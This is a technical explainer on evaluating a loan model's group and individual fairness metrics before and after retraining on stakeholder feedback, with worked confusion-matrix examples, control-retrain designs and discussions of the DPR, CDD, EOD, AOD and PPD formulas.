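# Measuring group and individual fairness on many metrics before and after a model is retrained

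## Fairness metrics, model updates and stakeholder feedback: the basics

Fairness metrics are numbers that describe how a decision-making model treats different people or groups. Lenders, hospitals and employers use such models, and a metric lets an evaluator quantify a concern about discrimination, for instance by computing the difference between the shares of women and men who get a loan. There is no agreed metric. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 20, many of which conflict with one another.

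The large number of fairness metrics makes it hard to compare a model before and after a change. Suppose applicants complain about a lender's model and the lender retrains it on their feedback. An evaluator scores the old and new versions on five fairness metrics and finds that three improve and two get worse. Someone must then judge whether the model became fairer, because the five scores alone don't determine the answer.

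### How a loan model decides, and how to count its mistakes

A loan model of this kind is a binary classifier, which means it sorts each application into one of two classes, approve or reject. It usually uses income, employment, debts and other details on the form to compute a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The lender then picks a threshold and approves everyone who scores at or above it. With a threshold of 0.60, an applicant who scores 0.61 gets the loan and one who scores 0.59 does not, even though their scores are nearly the same.

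To judge the decisions, the evaluator needs the true label, which records what actually happened. Throughout, a positive decision means the loan was approved, and a positive true label means it was repaid. Many credit models predict default instead, so a high score counts against the applicant. For this reason, Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, had to read one fairness ratio in the opposite direction for two lending datasets.

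Crossing decisions with true labels gives four counts, which together form the confusion matrix. Here it is for 100 imaginary applicants:

| | Repaid | Did not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 56 (true positives) | 9 (false positives) | 65 |
| Rejected | 14 (false negatives) | 21 (true negatives) | 35 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The bottom row is hard to fill in because rejected applicants never get the chance to repay, so the lender rarely learns their true labels. Evaluators therefore tend to use past loans with known outcomes, but those borrowers had already passed some earlier screening.

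Most group metrics start from five rates calculated from the matrix. The last column shows what happens if the lender lowers the threshold so that 63 of the 70 repayers and 15 of the 30 defaulters get a loan.

| Rate | How to compute it | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Repayers among all applicants | 70% | 70% |
| Selection rate | Approvals among all applicants | 65% | 78% |
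| True-positive rate (TPR) | Approvals among repayers | 80% | 90% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Approvals among defaulters | 30% | 50% |
| Precision | Repayers among those approved | 86% | 81% |

Changing the threshold doesn't change the base rate, which depends only on the applicants, but it does change the other rates. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains that raising a threshold generally reduces both true and false positives, and lowering it increases both. With a lower threshold, more applicants who would repay get loans, but so do more who will default. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and to whom. A wrongly rejected applicant misses out on a loan, while a wrongly approved one costs the lender money and may end up with a debt they can't repay.

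### Four kinds of fairness

When computed over the whole applicant pool, these rates measure how well the model works for the lender. To assess fairness, the evaluator has to compare them between people, and there are several ways to do that.

Group fairness metrics compare a rate between groups that differ in a protected attribute, such as gender, age or marital status. If 80% of creditworthy men and 70% of creditworthy women get a loan, the fairness gap in the true-positive rate is ten percentage points.

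Subgroup fairness, also called intersectional fairness, applies the same comparison to groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as older unmarried women. A model can treat women and men alike on average, and old and young people alike on average, and still treat one of these groups badly.

Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar decisions, whatever group they belong to. Someone must first define "similar", and it is not obvious whether two loan applicants with the same income but different jobs should count as similar.

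A decision about an applicant is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the applicant's protected attribute been different. In the simplest version of the test, the evaluator changes only that attribute, although an applicant of a different gender or age would often have had a different job and income too.

An evaluator cannot assume that improving one kind of fairness improves another. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews work showing that group and individual fairness are often mathematically incompatible. For example, if a lender equalises approval rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, two applicants from different groups with nearly identical files can get opposite decisions.

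All four kinds concern outcomes. People also care whether the procedure made sense and whether they were treated with respect. An applicant who marks a decision "unfair" may be objecting to either of these, which outcome metrics don't measure.

### What counts as an update, and who has a say in it

An update is any change to the system that can alter the decision on the same application. Retraining on newer data is the obvious example, but much smaller changes also count. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes several updates to a system that screens job candidates, each of which has a counterpart in lending. The HR department might periodically retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. It might use the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist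 cut-off, without changing the code or the training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one.

Sometimes a model's performance changes because a system that supplies its inputs has changed. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system's risk score feeds another system's alarms. A sensible recalibration of the first system can degrade the second, even if the second is unchanged. A lender that buys credit scores from an outside provider faces the same risk.

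Developers usually update a model from feedback by changing either the training labels or the feature weights. If a participant calls a rejection unfair, the developer can add that application to the training data with the opposite label. If a participant thinks income should count for more and gender for less, the developer can adjust the weights of those features and train the model again. A feedback instance is one judgement on one case. Taka and colleagues collected both kinds of feedback from lay people in two studies of a loan model.

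The stakeholders are the people whom the decisions affect and the people who have to answer for them. Loan applicants know their own circumstances and bear the consequences of a wrong rejection. Loan officers see many files and know the signs of default. Regulators rarely look at individual files but can demand evidence about groups. These parties may well disagree about what is fair, and applicants can differ as much from one another as from loan officers. Feedback appeals to Taka and colleagues partly because it could spare AI experts from choosing the fairness metric for everyone else. However, somebody still has to choose the metrics used to evaluate the feedback's effects.

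### Why an audit at launch does not cover the next version

Organisations typically audit a model once, before deployment. Narla notes that AIF360 and Fairlearn, two widely used open-source toolkits for computing fairness metrics, each produce a static report from a single evaluation. In Narla's example, a credit model passes at launch and the lender retrains it six months later. Accuracy, which the business dashboard shows, holds steady. The gap in approval rates widens past the level that would have blocked the launch, but no alert fires because nobody is measuring it.

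Narla's lender is hypothetical, but evidence from medicine shows that updates do change fairness gaps, and in no consistent direction. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used 2013 data from US veterans' hospitals to train three models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They followed the models through 2023, using a dataset of 1.7 million surgical cases in all. They compared the original models with versions that they recalibrated whenever overall performance slipped, adjusting the predicted probabilities to match how often the outcome really occurred. In all three original models, the accuracy gap between women and men grew. Updating brought the gap back to near its starting size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the mortality model, and made no detectable difference in the pneumonia model. The study is exploratory,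 and surgery is not lending, but any lender will recognize the procedure. The researchers timed and chose the updates based on performance in the whole population, where men outnumbered women ten to one.

An audit can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a recession cuts the base rate among the 100 applicants above from 70% to 50%, while the model still approves 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters. The selection rate falls from 65% to 55% and precision from 86% to 73%. If the recession hits only one group, the gaps between groups in selection rate and precision will change without any update. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that when only the base rates within groups change, metrics built on true-positive and false-positive rates stay exactly the same, while others can change even for a fixed classifier. So differences between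 last year's audit of the old model and this year's audit of the new one may reflect the recession rather than the update. An evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping an unchanged copy of the old model, called a frozen model, and scoring it on the same people as the updated model.

The time an audit takes is another obstacle. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, point out that a comprehensive audit can take several months of work across engineering, legal and compliance teams, during which the owner may want to change the model. They propose that the auditor learn in advance what kinds of model the owner might switch to and identify which would preserve the audited property. This is useful for a single metric, and their main case is the gap in approval rates between groups. But a new model can approve the same share of each group while approving different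 people, so a guarantee on approval rates doesn't cover error rates or how individuals are treated.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 43*, in its wording before this year's amendments, exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined and documented those changes at the first assessment. Schnurr finds it unclear whether routine retraining or a lower cut-off counts as a substantial modification, and observes that providers can influence the answer by defining the first assessment broadly. For systems that control access to essential services, including credit scoring, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Whether or not the law requires a new assessment, fairness metrics measured on the old version do not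 describe the new version's decisions.

### Three sources of difficulty

Evaluators need to repeat the audit for every version, but they still face the problem of the five metrics, partly because metrics conflict. In the pneumonia model that Davis and colleagues did not update, the accuracy gap between women and men widened over the years, while the calibration gap narrowed because predictions for men got worse. Updating the model improved calibration more for men than for women, which left a larger calibration gap than the original model had in later years. An evaluator who looked only at that gap would have preferred the original model, even though its predictions were worse.

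Estimates are also noisy. If a test set contains 40 creditworthy applicants from some group, one changed decision moves that group's true-positive rate by 2.5 percentage points, as much as many of the improvements that might be claimed for an update. Larger samples help less than one would hope. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) simulated audits of updated models for which they could calculate the true change. One audit, which they chose to illustrate the danger, had 1,250 observations in each of ten reporting periods. Its estimate showed the gap in true-positive rates shrinking by 1.9 percentage points when the gap had actually grown by 2.1.

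Fairness scores can also depend on the analyst's choices, such as where to cut age into groups, what to do with very small groups and which records to exclude. Ceross and Zhu cite earlier work by Simson and colleagues in which decisions like these changed the fairness scores of identical predictions. Narla applied a standard correction, which sets separate thresholds for each group, to models for lending, criminal justice, health care and other fields. Among the 14 cases with a large initial gap in approval rates, the correction narrowed the disparity in nine and failed to in five. Each of the five failures reversed when Narla made one of two changes to the measurement, either requiring a minimum group size or fitting the thresholds on held-out data. Both changes are reasonable, but an analyst who makes them only after seeing a disappointing result can turn a failure into a success without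 changing the model.

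## Retraining on stakeholder feedback and choosing the models to compare

When an applicant calls a loan decision unfair, the developer has to turn the complaint into something a training program can use. Different ways of doing this can produce quite different models from the same complaints. An evaluator needs to know the method before choosing which models to compare, because it affects what else changes besides the feedback.

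### From a complaint to a training example

Taka and colleagues worked with Home Credit, a public dataset of loan applications. They trained a model on 70,000 past applications with 49 features each, using XGBoost, a software library that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees to get a score. In their first study, 58 lay people looked through the model's decisions on 1,000 further applications. They could mark a decision as fair or unfair and propose a different weight for each feature. The researchers then retrained the model in three ways:

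| Method | Cases marked "unfair" | Cases marked "fair" | Proposed feature weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Add with the opposite label | Add with the label unchanged | Ignore |
| Unfair labels only | Add with the opposite label | Leave out | Ignore |
| Labels and weights | Add with the opposite label | Add with the label unchanged | Pass to XGBoost |

They tried leaving out the "fair" cases because people may find it easier to spot a problem than to vouch for a decision. Another reason to be wary of these cases is that the 1,000 applications had no recorded outcome, so the only label available was the model's own decision. Each "fair" mark therefore retrains the model on its own decision as if it were correct.

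If the applications do have recorded outcomes, as in the second study by Taka and colleagues, the developer must be careful to flip the model's decision and not the recorded outcome. Suppose the model rejects an applicant who in fact repaid, and a participant calls the rejection unfair. Flipping the decision gives "approve", as the participant wanted, but flipping the outcome instead changes "repaid" to "did not repay" and trains the model to reject such people. The paper describes flipping the "target value", which could mean either. An evaluator can check which one the code flips by tracing a few complaints through it by hand.

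The developer also decides how much each complaint counts. If 500 complaints are added to 70,000 ordinary applications and each case has the same weight, the complaints make up 0.7% of the training data. If the developer instead gives the two sets the same total weight, each complaint counts as much as 140 ordinary applications. Taka and colleagues adjusted the weights of all training cases to "equalize the contribution" of the feedback and the older data, and to correct for the imbalance between the two classes. That adjustment could shift the model's decisions regardless of what the participants said.

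People can also object to the reason for a decision. If a participant complains that gender influenced a rejection, the developer can add copies of the application to the training data with the gender changed and the label kept the same. This pushes the model to treat the copies alike. The developer can use the participant's complaint this way without anyone having to say whether the applicant deserved the loan.

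### What feature weights do in XGBoost

A participant who halves the weight of gender probably expects gender to count half as much. A developer could do roughly that in logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. But in XGBoost, according to its documentation, the `feature_weights` setting sets the probability of selecting each feature during column sampling, which considers only a random share of the features for each tree, level of a tree or split.

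By default that share is 1, so the program considers every feature every time, whatever its probability, and the participants' weights should have no effect. XGBoost's *Demo for using feature weight to change column sampling* samples 20% of the features at each split. In the forum thread *Feature_weights does not work as expected*, one user had hoped feature weights would work like a penalty on individual features and learned that they are a probability distribution.

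Even with feature sampling on, a low weight only makes a feature available less often. A tree can still rely on gender as heavily as before when gender is sampled, and can use occupation or other features that correlate with gender when it isn't. XGBoost also accepts only one set of feature weights per training run, so a developer who wants one model from many people's proposals has to merge them.

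In the first study, the "labels" and "labels and weights" models had different training data, because only 49 of the 58 participants proposed weights and the second method used only cases that had both a label and weights. A difference between their results therefore would not prove that the weights had an effect. Training twice on the same data with the same random seed, once with the weights and once without, would isolate their effect. If every score is identical, the weights had no effect.

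### One model for everyone or one for each person

Taka and colleagues trained a global model on all participants' feedback and a personalized model on each participant's. They built each personalized model by adding the participant's cases one at a time and retraining from scratch after each one. The fairness metrics varied so much between steps that the researchers reported a running average. This average covers every model in the sequence, so it can differ from the score of the last model, which was trained on all of the participant's feedback.

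Personalized models are useful for seeing how far people disagree, but a lender would normally need one policy for all applicants. A developer who pools the feedback to train a single model has to decide how to handle the disagreements. The participants saw the applications in the same order, and many judged the same ones, so the pooled training data could contain the same application several times with conflicting labels.

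In the second study, 66 participants saw how each judgement changed the model's accuracy and two group metrics, and could undo their latest feedback if they disliked the effect. This gave them more control, but it also let them select feedback by its effect on those metrics. If the displayed values come from the same records as the final evaluation, the final scores on those metrics will tend to look too good. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the 100 applications that participants judged were part of the 1,000-record test set or additional to it. If they were part of it, up to a tenth of the test records could also have entered the training data with changed labels.

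### Letting stakeholders choose the metric

Stakeholders can influence the choice of metric instead of the training data. Taka and colleagues describe several earlier attempts. In one, parents and social workers explored a model's decisions about child maltreatment cases, read explanations of fairness metrics and picked among them. In others, researchers asked people which outcomes they preferred in a set of scenarios, or which of two models, then looked for the metric that best fitted the answers. A developer could also ask people to weight several metrics, then search for the model with the best weighted score.

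These methods make the stakeholders' values explicit, but lay people may struggle to distinguish similar metrics, and the result depends on which scenarios or models the researchers show them. If a developer trains a model to improve a metric that applicants chose, an improvement on that metric shows mainly that the training worked, and the evaluator learns more from the metrics that nobody targeted. When people instead only label cases as unfair, no metric is the target, so the evaluator has to justify the whole set of metrics on other grounds.

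### Why a frozen model is not enough

Scoring the frozen and updated models on the same recent applicants removes the effect of changes in the population, such as those caused by the recession in the earlier example. *Fairness Drift* (2026) describes a similar effect in property valuation, where disparities change because valuations stay fixed while prices rise faster in some areas than in others.

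However, the updated model differs from the frozen one in more than the feedback. The developer has also retrained it, perhaps on newer applications, with a new random draw of training cases and new case weights. Any of these can change a fairness gap. Taka and colleagues compared their retrained models with the initial model, so the changes they report, many of them only a few per cent, combine the effects of the feedback and the retraining.

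To separate the two, the developer needs to retrain a control model using the same procedure and data but without the feedback. For the first loan study, that would mean retraining on the original applications with the same class-balancing method, but without the cases that participants had judged. One control would be enough for all the personalized models, since they differ only in the feedback.

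| Comparison | What differs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Updated model and frozen model | Feedback, new data and retraining | Whether applicants now face a smaller gap |
| Control retrain and frozen model | New data and retraining | How far the gap moves without feedback |
| Updated model and control retrain | Feedback | What the feedback added |
| Updated model and random-flip retrain | Which cases people chose | Whether their choice of cases mattered |

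The random-flip retrain in the last row is optional. If participants object mostly to rejections, flipping those labels adds approvals to the training data and may make the model more lenient with everyone. That alone can narrow a gap. To check, the developer adds the same number of randomly chosen cases with the same mix of labels. If the gap narrows just as much, the participants' judgement about particular applicants contributed little to the change.

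The lender may not care where an improvement came from. To decide whether to deploy a particular new model, it needs the comparison with the frozen model, and the control only helps explain the result. But the claim that listening to applicants made the model fairer depends on the control, as does any decision to pay for another round of feedback. Ceross and Zhu make a similar distinction in their work on audits. They treat the updated models as fixed and measure what those models do, and they note that the expected future performance of an updating policy needs a separate evaluation.

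### How far gaps move without any feedback

Even a mild update can change a model's fairness. Davis and colleagues only recalibrated the surgical models they studied, between two and six times in ten years, yet several of the gaps between women and men changed. The gaps between Black and White patients changed less. In the pneumonia model, accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened.

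Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) did retrain from scratch in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*. They used four datasets covering 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes to predict the weeks in which patients would have repeated episodes of severely high blood sugar. They divided each dataset into six periods and compared four policies: never retraining, retraining on the latest period only, retraining on a random subset of past data, and retraining on all past data. The table shows the average gap in true-positive rates between two groups, in percentage points.

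| Protected attribute | No retraining | Latest period | Random subset | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Without any feedback, the gap by education shrank by five to ten points, depending on how the researchers retrained the model. A lender that had collected complaints at the same time could easily have credited the complaints with a change of this size. Because the size of the change depended on the retraining policy, the control has to follow the same procedure as the updated model.

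The ranking of the policies is less certain. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that using only the latest period's data consistently increased disparities, but in their averages that policy has the smallest gap by sex. Each dataset has only 99 to 181 patients, so some of these differences may be noise. They also found that up to 7% of predictions flipped between one retraining and the next. Unstable predictions affected 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones, a difference that overall accuracy would not reveal.

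Fairness gaps can change even when the data stay the same. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks on US census records to predict people's incomes. They repeated the training 50 times, changing only the random choices. The fairness gap between women and men varied widely from run to run, while overall performance varied far less.

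The network's initial weights and the order of its training cases were both random. When Ganesh and colleagues fixed the order and varied the initial weights, the fairness scores of different runs rose and fell almost together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation dropped to 0.04 when they varied the order instead, so the order of the data accounted for nearly all the variation in fairness. The share of predictions that changed was almost twice as high for high-earning women, the smallest group in the data, as for any other group.

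### Running each arm with several seeds

A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, so changing it produces a different model that the same procedure could equally well have produced. Comparing one updated model with one control retrain can therefore mislead. Suppose the fairness gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two single models then has a standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, of about 2.1 points, so chance could easily explain an apparent improvement of two points. With 20 updated models and 20 control retrains, the standard error of the difference between the averages falls to about 0.5 points. The limited number of test records adds further uncertainty.

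The findings on data order don't carry over directly to XGBoost, which builds trees instead of passing through the data in a shuffled order. Its main random elements are the sampling of rows and columns, and both are off by default. A developer could change the seed 20 times, get 20 practically identical models, and learn little about how sensitive the model is to its training data. Other steps may be random, though. Taka and colleagues balanced the classes by discarding some of the more common cases, and a different draw would have discarded different people. The seed should control this step too. If nothing in the procedure is random, the developer can resample the training records with replacement and train a model on each new sample.

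Using the same list of seeds for the control and updated arms gives each pair of models the same draw of ordinary training cases. Differences within pairs are then usually less noisy than differences between unrelated models.

The lender will still deploy only one model, and it should decide how to choose that model before anyone sees the fairness scores. Otherwise a developer can train 20 models, pick the one with the smallest gap between groups and present a chance result as an improvement. Ganesh and colleagues showed that the gap can also be manipulated deliberately. They could widen or narrow it by rearranging the data for a single extra round of training, with a fairly small effect on overall performance.

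### What to hold fixed

All the models should score the same records, none of which should have been used in training. Ceross and Zhu also exclude any record that influenced a decision about whether or how to update the model. When a model is retrained on feedback, these rules exclude the applications that people judged. If a model was trained on an applicant's corrected label, its score for that applicant is weak evidence of how well it will score new applicants.

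The definitions of the groups, including any age cut-offs, must stay the same as well.

Preprocessing, such as filling in missing incomes and rescaling loan amounts, needs more care because it is part of the model. Ceross and Zhu define each classifier to include its preprocessing and its cut-off. The frozen model should therefore receive the raw application and preprocess it in the old way. If the developer changes how missing incomes are filled in when adding the feedback, the control retrain should use the new method too. Otherwise the measured effect of the feedback will include the effect of the new method.

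#### Threshold or selection rate

Retraining can raise all the scores, so that a threshold of 0.60 approves more people than before. This may narrow the gaps in approval and true-positive rates without making the scores any fairer. A model that approves everyone, for example, has no gap in either rate. An evaluator can therefore compare the models twice, first at their intended thresholds, to see what applicants will experience, and then at thresholds where both models approve the same share of applicants, to see whether retraining changed who ranks above whom.

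These comparisons can give very different results. The simplest adjustments available to Davis and colleagues raise, lower or stretch all the predicted risks, usually without changing the order of the patients. Such an update can change which patients cross a fixed cut-off, and so change every error gap, but at a matched selection rate it would flag the same patients as the original model.

#### Numerical precision

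A model's decisions also depend slightly on how the computer does the arithmetic. Numbers with more digits take more memory and time, so operators often round them, especially in large models. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested whether differences in arithmetic can change the result of a fairness audit. They ran trained models for income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission on several kinds of hardware, keeping the models, records and thresholds the same.

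Changing only the arithmetic altered at most a few dozen decisions in any set of tens of thousands, all close to the threshold, and reversed no verdict under the prespecified tests. No decisions changed for logistic regression or tree models, which include XGBoost. When Zhang and Chu weighted the survey records to represent the population, one gap crossed the tolerance of 0.05, but it moved only from 0.04999 to 0.0501 on one graphics processor and 0.0503 on another.

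More aggressive rounding had larger effects. In one test, a language model with 24 billion parameters used census records to judge whether each of 20,000 people had a job. Zhang and Chu ran it at full precision and then in FP8, a format that stores numbers in eight bits. They compared its results for women and men, with a tolerance of 0.05 for each gap.

| | Full precision | FP8, same threshold | FP8, same number selected |
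|---|---|---|---|
| Share selected | 45% | 54% | 45% |
| Gap in selection rates | 0.0567 | 0.0417 | 0.0541 |
| Larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates | 0.0515 | 0.0394 | 0.0481 |

At the original threshold, the model failed both fairness tests at full precision and passed both in FP8. Much of the change came from the FP8 model selecting more people. When Zhang and Chu matched the number selected, the gap in selection rates was again above the tolerance. The error-rate gap stayed just below it, but the change was small enough to be sampling error. The full-precision results were also uncertain, since the 95% intervals around both gaps included the tolerance of 0.05. With survey weights, the model already passed the error-rate test at full precision, and neither gap changed by more than chance could explain. Zhang and Chu conclude that they have not shown FP8 to be fairer.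 The FP8 setup also rounded the model's weights and used different serving software, so they don't attribute its effect to arithmetic alone.

For a lender with a tree model, numerical precision is therefore a minor concern. It matters more if the lender changes serving systems while retraining, particularly with a large language model. The safest course is to score the frozen model, the controls and the updated model on the same system with the same settings.

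### When stakeholders dispute the labels

Holding the test labels fixed is a problem when the feedback disputes those labels. True-positive rates, false-positive rates and precision, unlike approval rates, treat the recorded outcome as the correct answer. If applicants think some recorded outcomes are a poor guide to who deserved a loan, a model that follows their advice will look worse on every metric that uses those outcomes.

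Of the 100 applicants in the earlier confusion matrix, 70 repaid and 30 did not. Suppose a panel of applicants decides that ten of the rejected defaulters should have received loans, perhaps because they fell behind only after the lender raised their interest rate. The panel accepts all the other outcomes. After retraining, the model approves those ten people and changes no other decision.

| | Before, recorded outcomes | After, recorded outcomes | Before, panel's labels | After, panel's labels |
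|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 67% | 67% | 77% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 63% | 45% | 45% |
| Precision | 86% | 75% | 86% | 88% |

The decisions are the same in both halves of the table. The update lowered accuracy by ten points and more than doubled the false-positive rate when measured against the recorded outcomes, but it raised accuracy by ten points and made nothing worse when measured against the panel's labels. If most of the ten applicants belong to one group, the fairness gaps can also move in opposite directions under the two sets of labels.

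Taka and colleagues tested the models from their first study on 30,000 held-out applications, using the original labels. The small accuracy losses they report may mean that the feedback made the model worse at predicting payment difficulties, but they may also partly reflect a disagreement about what the model should predict. The researchers ask whether participants who marked a decision "unfair" were judging its fairness or its correctness, and suggest that some may have been thinking of how subjective the recorded labels are.

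An evaluator might keep the original labels because they don't depend on the people whose feedback is being tested. If the evaluator replaced the labels with those people's views, almost any feedback would look successful. The original labels also allow comparison with earlier audits, and they record whether applicants repaid, which matters to both sides because a default harms the applicant as well as the lender. But a recorded default shows only that someone did not repay under the terms they received, not whether those terms were fair or whether the lender should have taken the risk.

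Alternatively, the evaluator can build a separate test set by asking people to make their own decisions on fresh applications, then check which model agrees with them more. This measures what the feedback was supposed to achieve. The judges should be different people from those whose feedback trained the model, and they should not see either model's decisions, which might sway them. Careful judgements are slow and expensive, so the test set will be small. People will also disagree, and the evaluator must decide in advance whether to use the majority view or report the spread. Many participants in the second loan study said they had too much information and too little time to give good feedback, so short online sessions may not produce good enough judgements.

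Using both sets of labels takes more work than using the recorded outcomes alone, but it is the better choice when the feedback challenges what the model is meant to predict. The evaluator can use the recorded outcomes for the full test set and have the panel judge a random sample of the same applications. Each application in the sample then has both labels, so the evaluator can see where they differ. If the updated model does worse on the recorded outcomes mainly in cases where the panel disputes them, the lender has to decide, as a matter of policy, which labels the model should follow. If it does worse where the panel and the records agree, the retraining has introduced errors.

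## Calculating group fairness metrics

Group fairness metrics take little arithmetic once the evaluator has chosen the models, test records and labels. But different formulas sometimes share a name, so two evaluators can get different scores from the same decisions. Taka and colleagues calculated five group metrics each for gender, marital status and age, which gives 15 numbers per model.

### Five metrics and three criteria

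The formulas below compare two groups, A and B, where B gets fewer loans. A "gap" is the higher of the two groups' rates minus the lower, so it is never negative.

| Metric | Criterion | Formula | Ideal value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity ratio (DPR) | Independence | Lowest selection rate ÷ highest selection rate | 1 (higher is better) | Do the groups get loans equally often? |
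| Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) | Independence | B's share of rejections − B's share of approvals, averaged over strata | 0 (closer is better) | Do they get loans equally often when their circumstances are comparable? |
| Equal opportunity difference (EOD) | Separation | Gap in TPR | 0 (lower is better) | Do people who would repay have the same chance of a loan? |
| Average odds difference (AOD) | Separation | ½ × (gap in TPR + gap in FPR) | 0 (lower is better) | Is that also true of people who would default? |
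| Predictive parity difference (PPD) | Sufficiency | Gap in precision | 0 (lower is better) | Do approved applicants repay equally often? |

The three criteria come from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. Independence means the chance of approval is the same in every group: P(approved | A) = P(approved | B). Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* lists statistical parity, group fairness and disparate impact among the other names for independence.

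Separation means that, among people with the same true label, each group has the same chance of approval. It requires equal TPRs among repayers and equal FPRs among defaulters. EOD covers only repayers, while AOD covers both.

Sufficiency means that among people who got the same decision, the same share repays in each group. PPD measures this only for approved applicants. To test it for rejected applicants too, the evaluator can compare the share of rejected applicants in each group who would have repaid.

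Suppose 70% of group A and 50% of group B would repay a loan, and a model predicts perfectly who they are. It would approve exactly those people, so EOD, AOD and PPD would all be zero, but DPR would be 0.71. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella et al., 2026) calls separation and sufficiency "conservative" for this reason. If past discrimination shaped the recorded outcomes, a model can meet both criteria and still reproduce that discrimination. Independence avoids this because it doesn't use the true labels. It is also the only one of the three that a lender can check without knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

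Not every metric fits under one criterion. *Fairness in machine learning* (de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues, 2026) lists equal accuracy across groups under independence, but Grazioso and colleagues put it outside all three criteria. The second view seems right, because accuracy depends on the true labels and two groups can have equal accuracy with very different kinds of error.

### A worked example with 1,000 applicants

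Group A has 600 applicants, of whom 420 would repay. Group B has 400, of whom 200 would repay. The example assumes that the evaluator knows the outcome for every applicant, including applicants the model rejects.

| | A, frozen | A, updated | B, frozen | B, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 336 | 315 | 120 | 140 |
| Repayers rejected | 84 | 105 | 80 | 60 |
| Defaulters approved | 72 | 63 | 40 | 70 |
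| Defaulters rejected | 108 | 117 | 160 | 130 |
| Selection rate | 68% | 63% | 40% | 52.5% |
| TPR | 80% | 75% | 60% | 70% |
| FPR | 40% | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| Precision | 82.4% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 66.7% |

Four of the five metrics, and overall accuracy, follow directly from these figures:

| | Frozen model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.40 ÷ 0.68 = 0.59 | 0.525 ÷ 0.63 = 0.83 |
| EOD | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05 |
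| AOD | ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20 | ½ × (0.05 + 0) = 0.025 |
| PPD | 0.824 − 0.750 = 0.07 | 0.833 − 0.667 = 0.17 |
| Accuracy | 724 ÷ 1,000 = 72.4% | 702 ÷ 1,000 = 70.2% |

DPR, EOD and AOD improved a great deal. PPD more than doubled, because 30 of the 50 extra approvals in group B went to people who defaulted. Sufficiency also got worse among rejected applicants. The share who would have repaid rose from 44% to 47% in group A and fell from 33% to 32% in group B, so the gap grew from 10 to 16 percentage points.

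#### Adding strata for CDD

CDD builds on a simpler metric, demographic disparity, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) defines as a group's share of all rejections minus its share of all approvals. Under the frozen model, group B accounts for 240 of the 432 rejections (56%) and 160 of the 568 approvals (28%), so its disparity is 0.27. Under the updated model, its disparity falls to 0.10.

To get the conditional version, the evaluator sorts applicants into strata, such as income bands, calculates the disparity in each and averages the results, weighting each stratum by its size. Suppose the frozen model's decisions break down like this:

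| Income band | A applicants | A approved | B applicants | B approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 516 | 387 (75%) | 120 | 90 (75%) |
| Lower | 84 | 21 (25%) | 280 | 70 (25%) |

The two groups have the same approval rate in both bands, so CDD is zero. The lender could argue that income explains the whole difference between the groups. That is a good defence only if income is a legitimate reason for the decision. Grazioso and colleagues describe this as a normative judgement, and warn that conditioning on a proxy for the protected attribute can hide a disparity.

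The average across strata can also hide a disparity. If group B is disadvantaged in the lower band and advantaged by the same amount in the higher band, the two disparities can cancel. Grazioso and colleagues avoid this by reporting the stratum with the largest gap in selection rates.

Evaluators need to check which formula their software uses for CDD. AIF360's `conditional_demographic_disparity` function has no separate strata and instead averages the disparities of the protected groups themselves, weighted by group size. With two groups, the disparities are always equal and opposite, so they cancel except for the difference in group size. For the frozen model, they are +0.27 for B and −0.27 for A, which gives a score of 0.4 × 0.27 − 0.6 × 0.27 = −0.055. The updated model scores −0.021. If the groups were the same size, any model would score zero.

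Taka and colleagues treat a CDD of zero or below as ideal and a lower value as better. Applying that rule to the AIF360 formula would suggest that the update made the example worse, even though group B's disparity fell by more than half. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) uses the name CDD for another family of measures, built from statistical distances because conditional parity is hard to achieve with many strata or continuous scores.

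### Who gains and who loses when a gap narrows

In the example, the gap in TPR shrank by 15 points. Ten of those points came from approving more of B's repayers, and five came from refusing more of A's. The updated model approved 20 more repayers in group B and turned down 21 more in group A, so it approved 455 repayers in total, one fewer than the frozen model.

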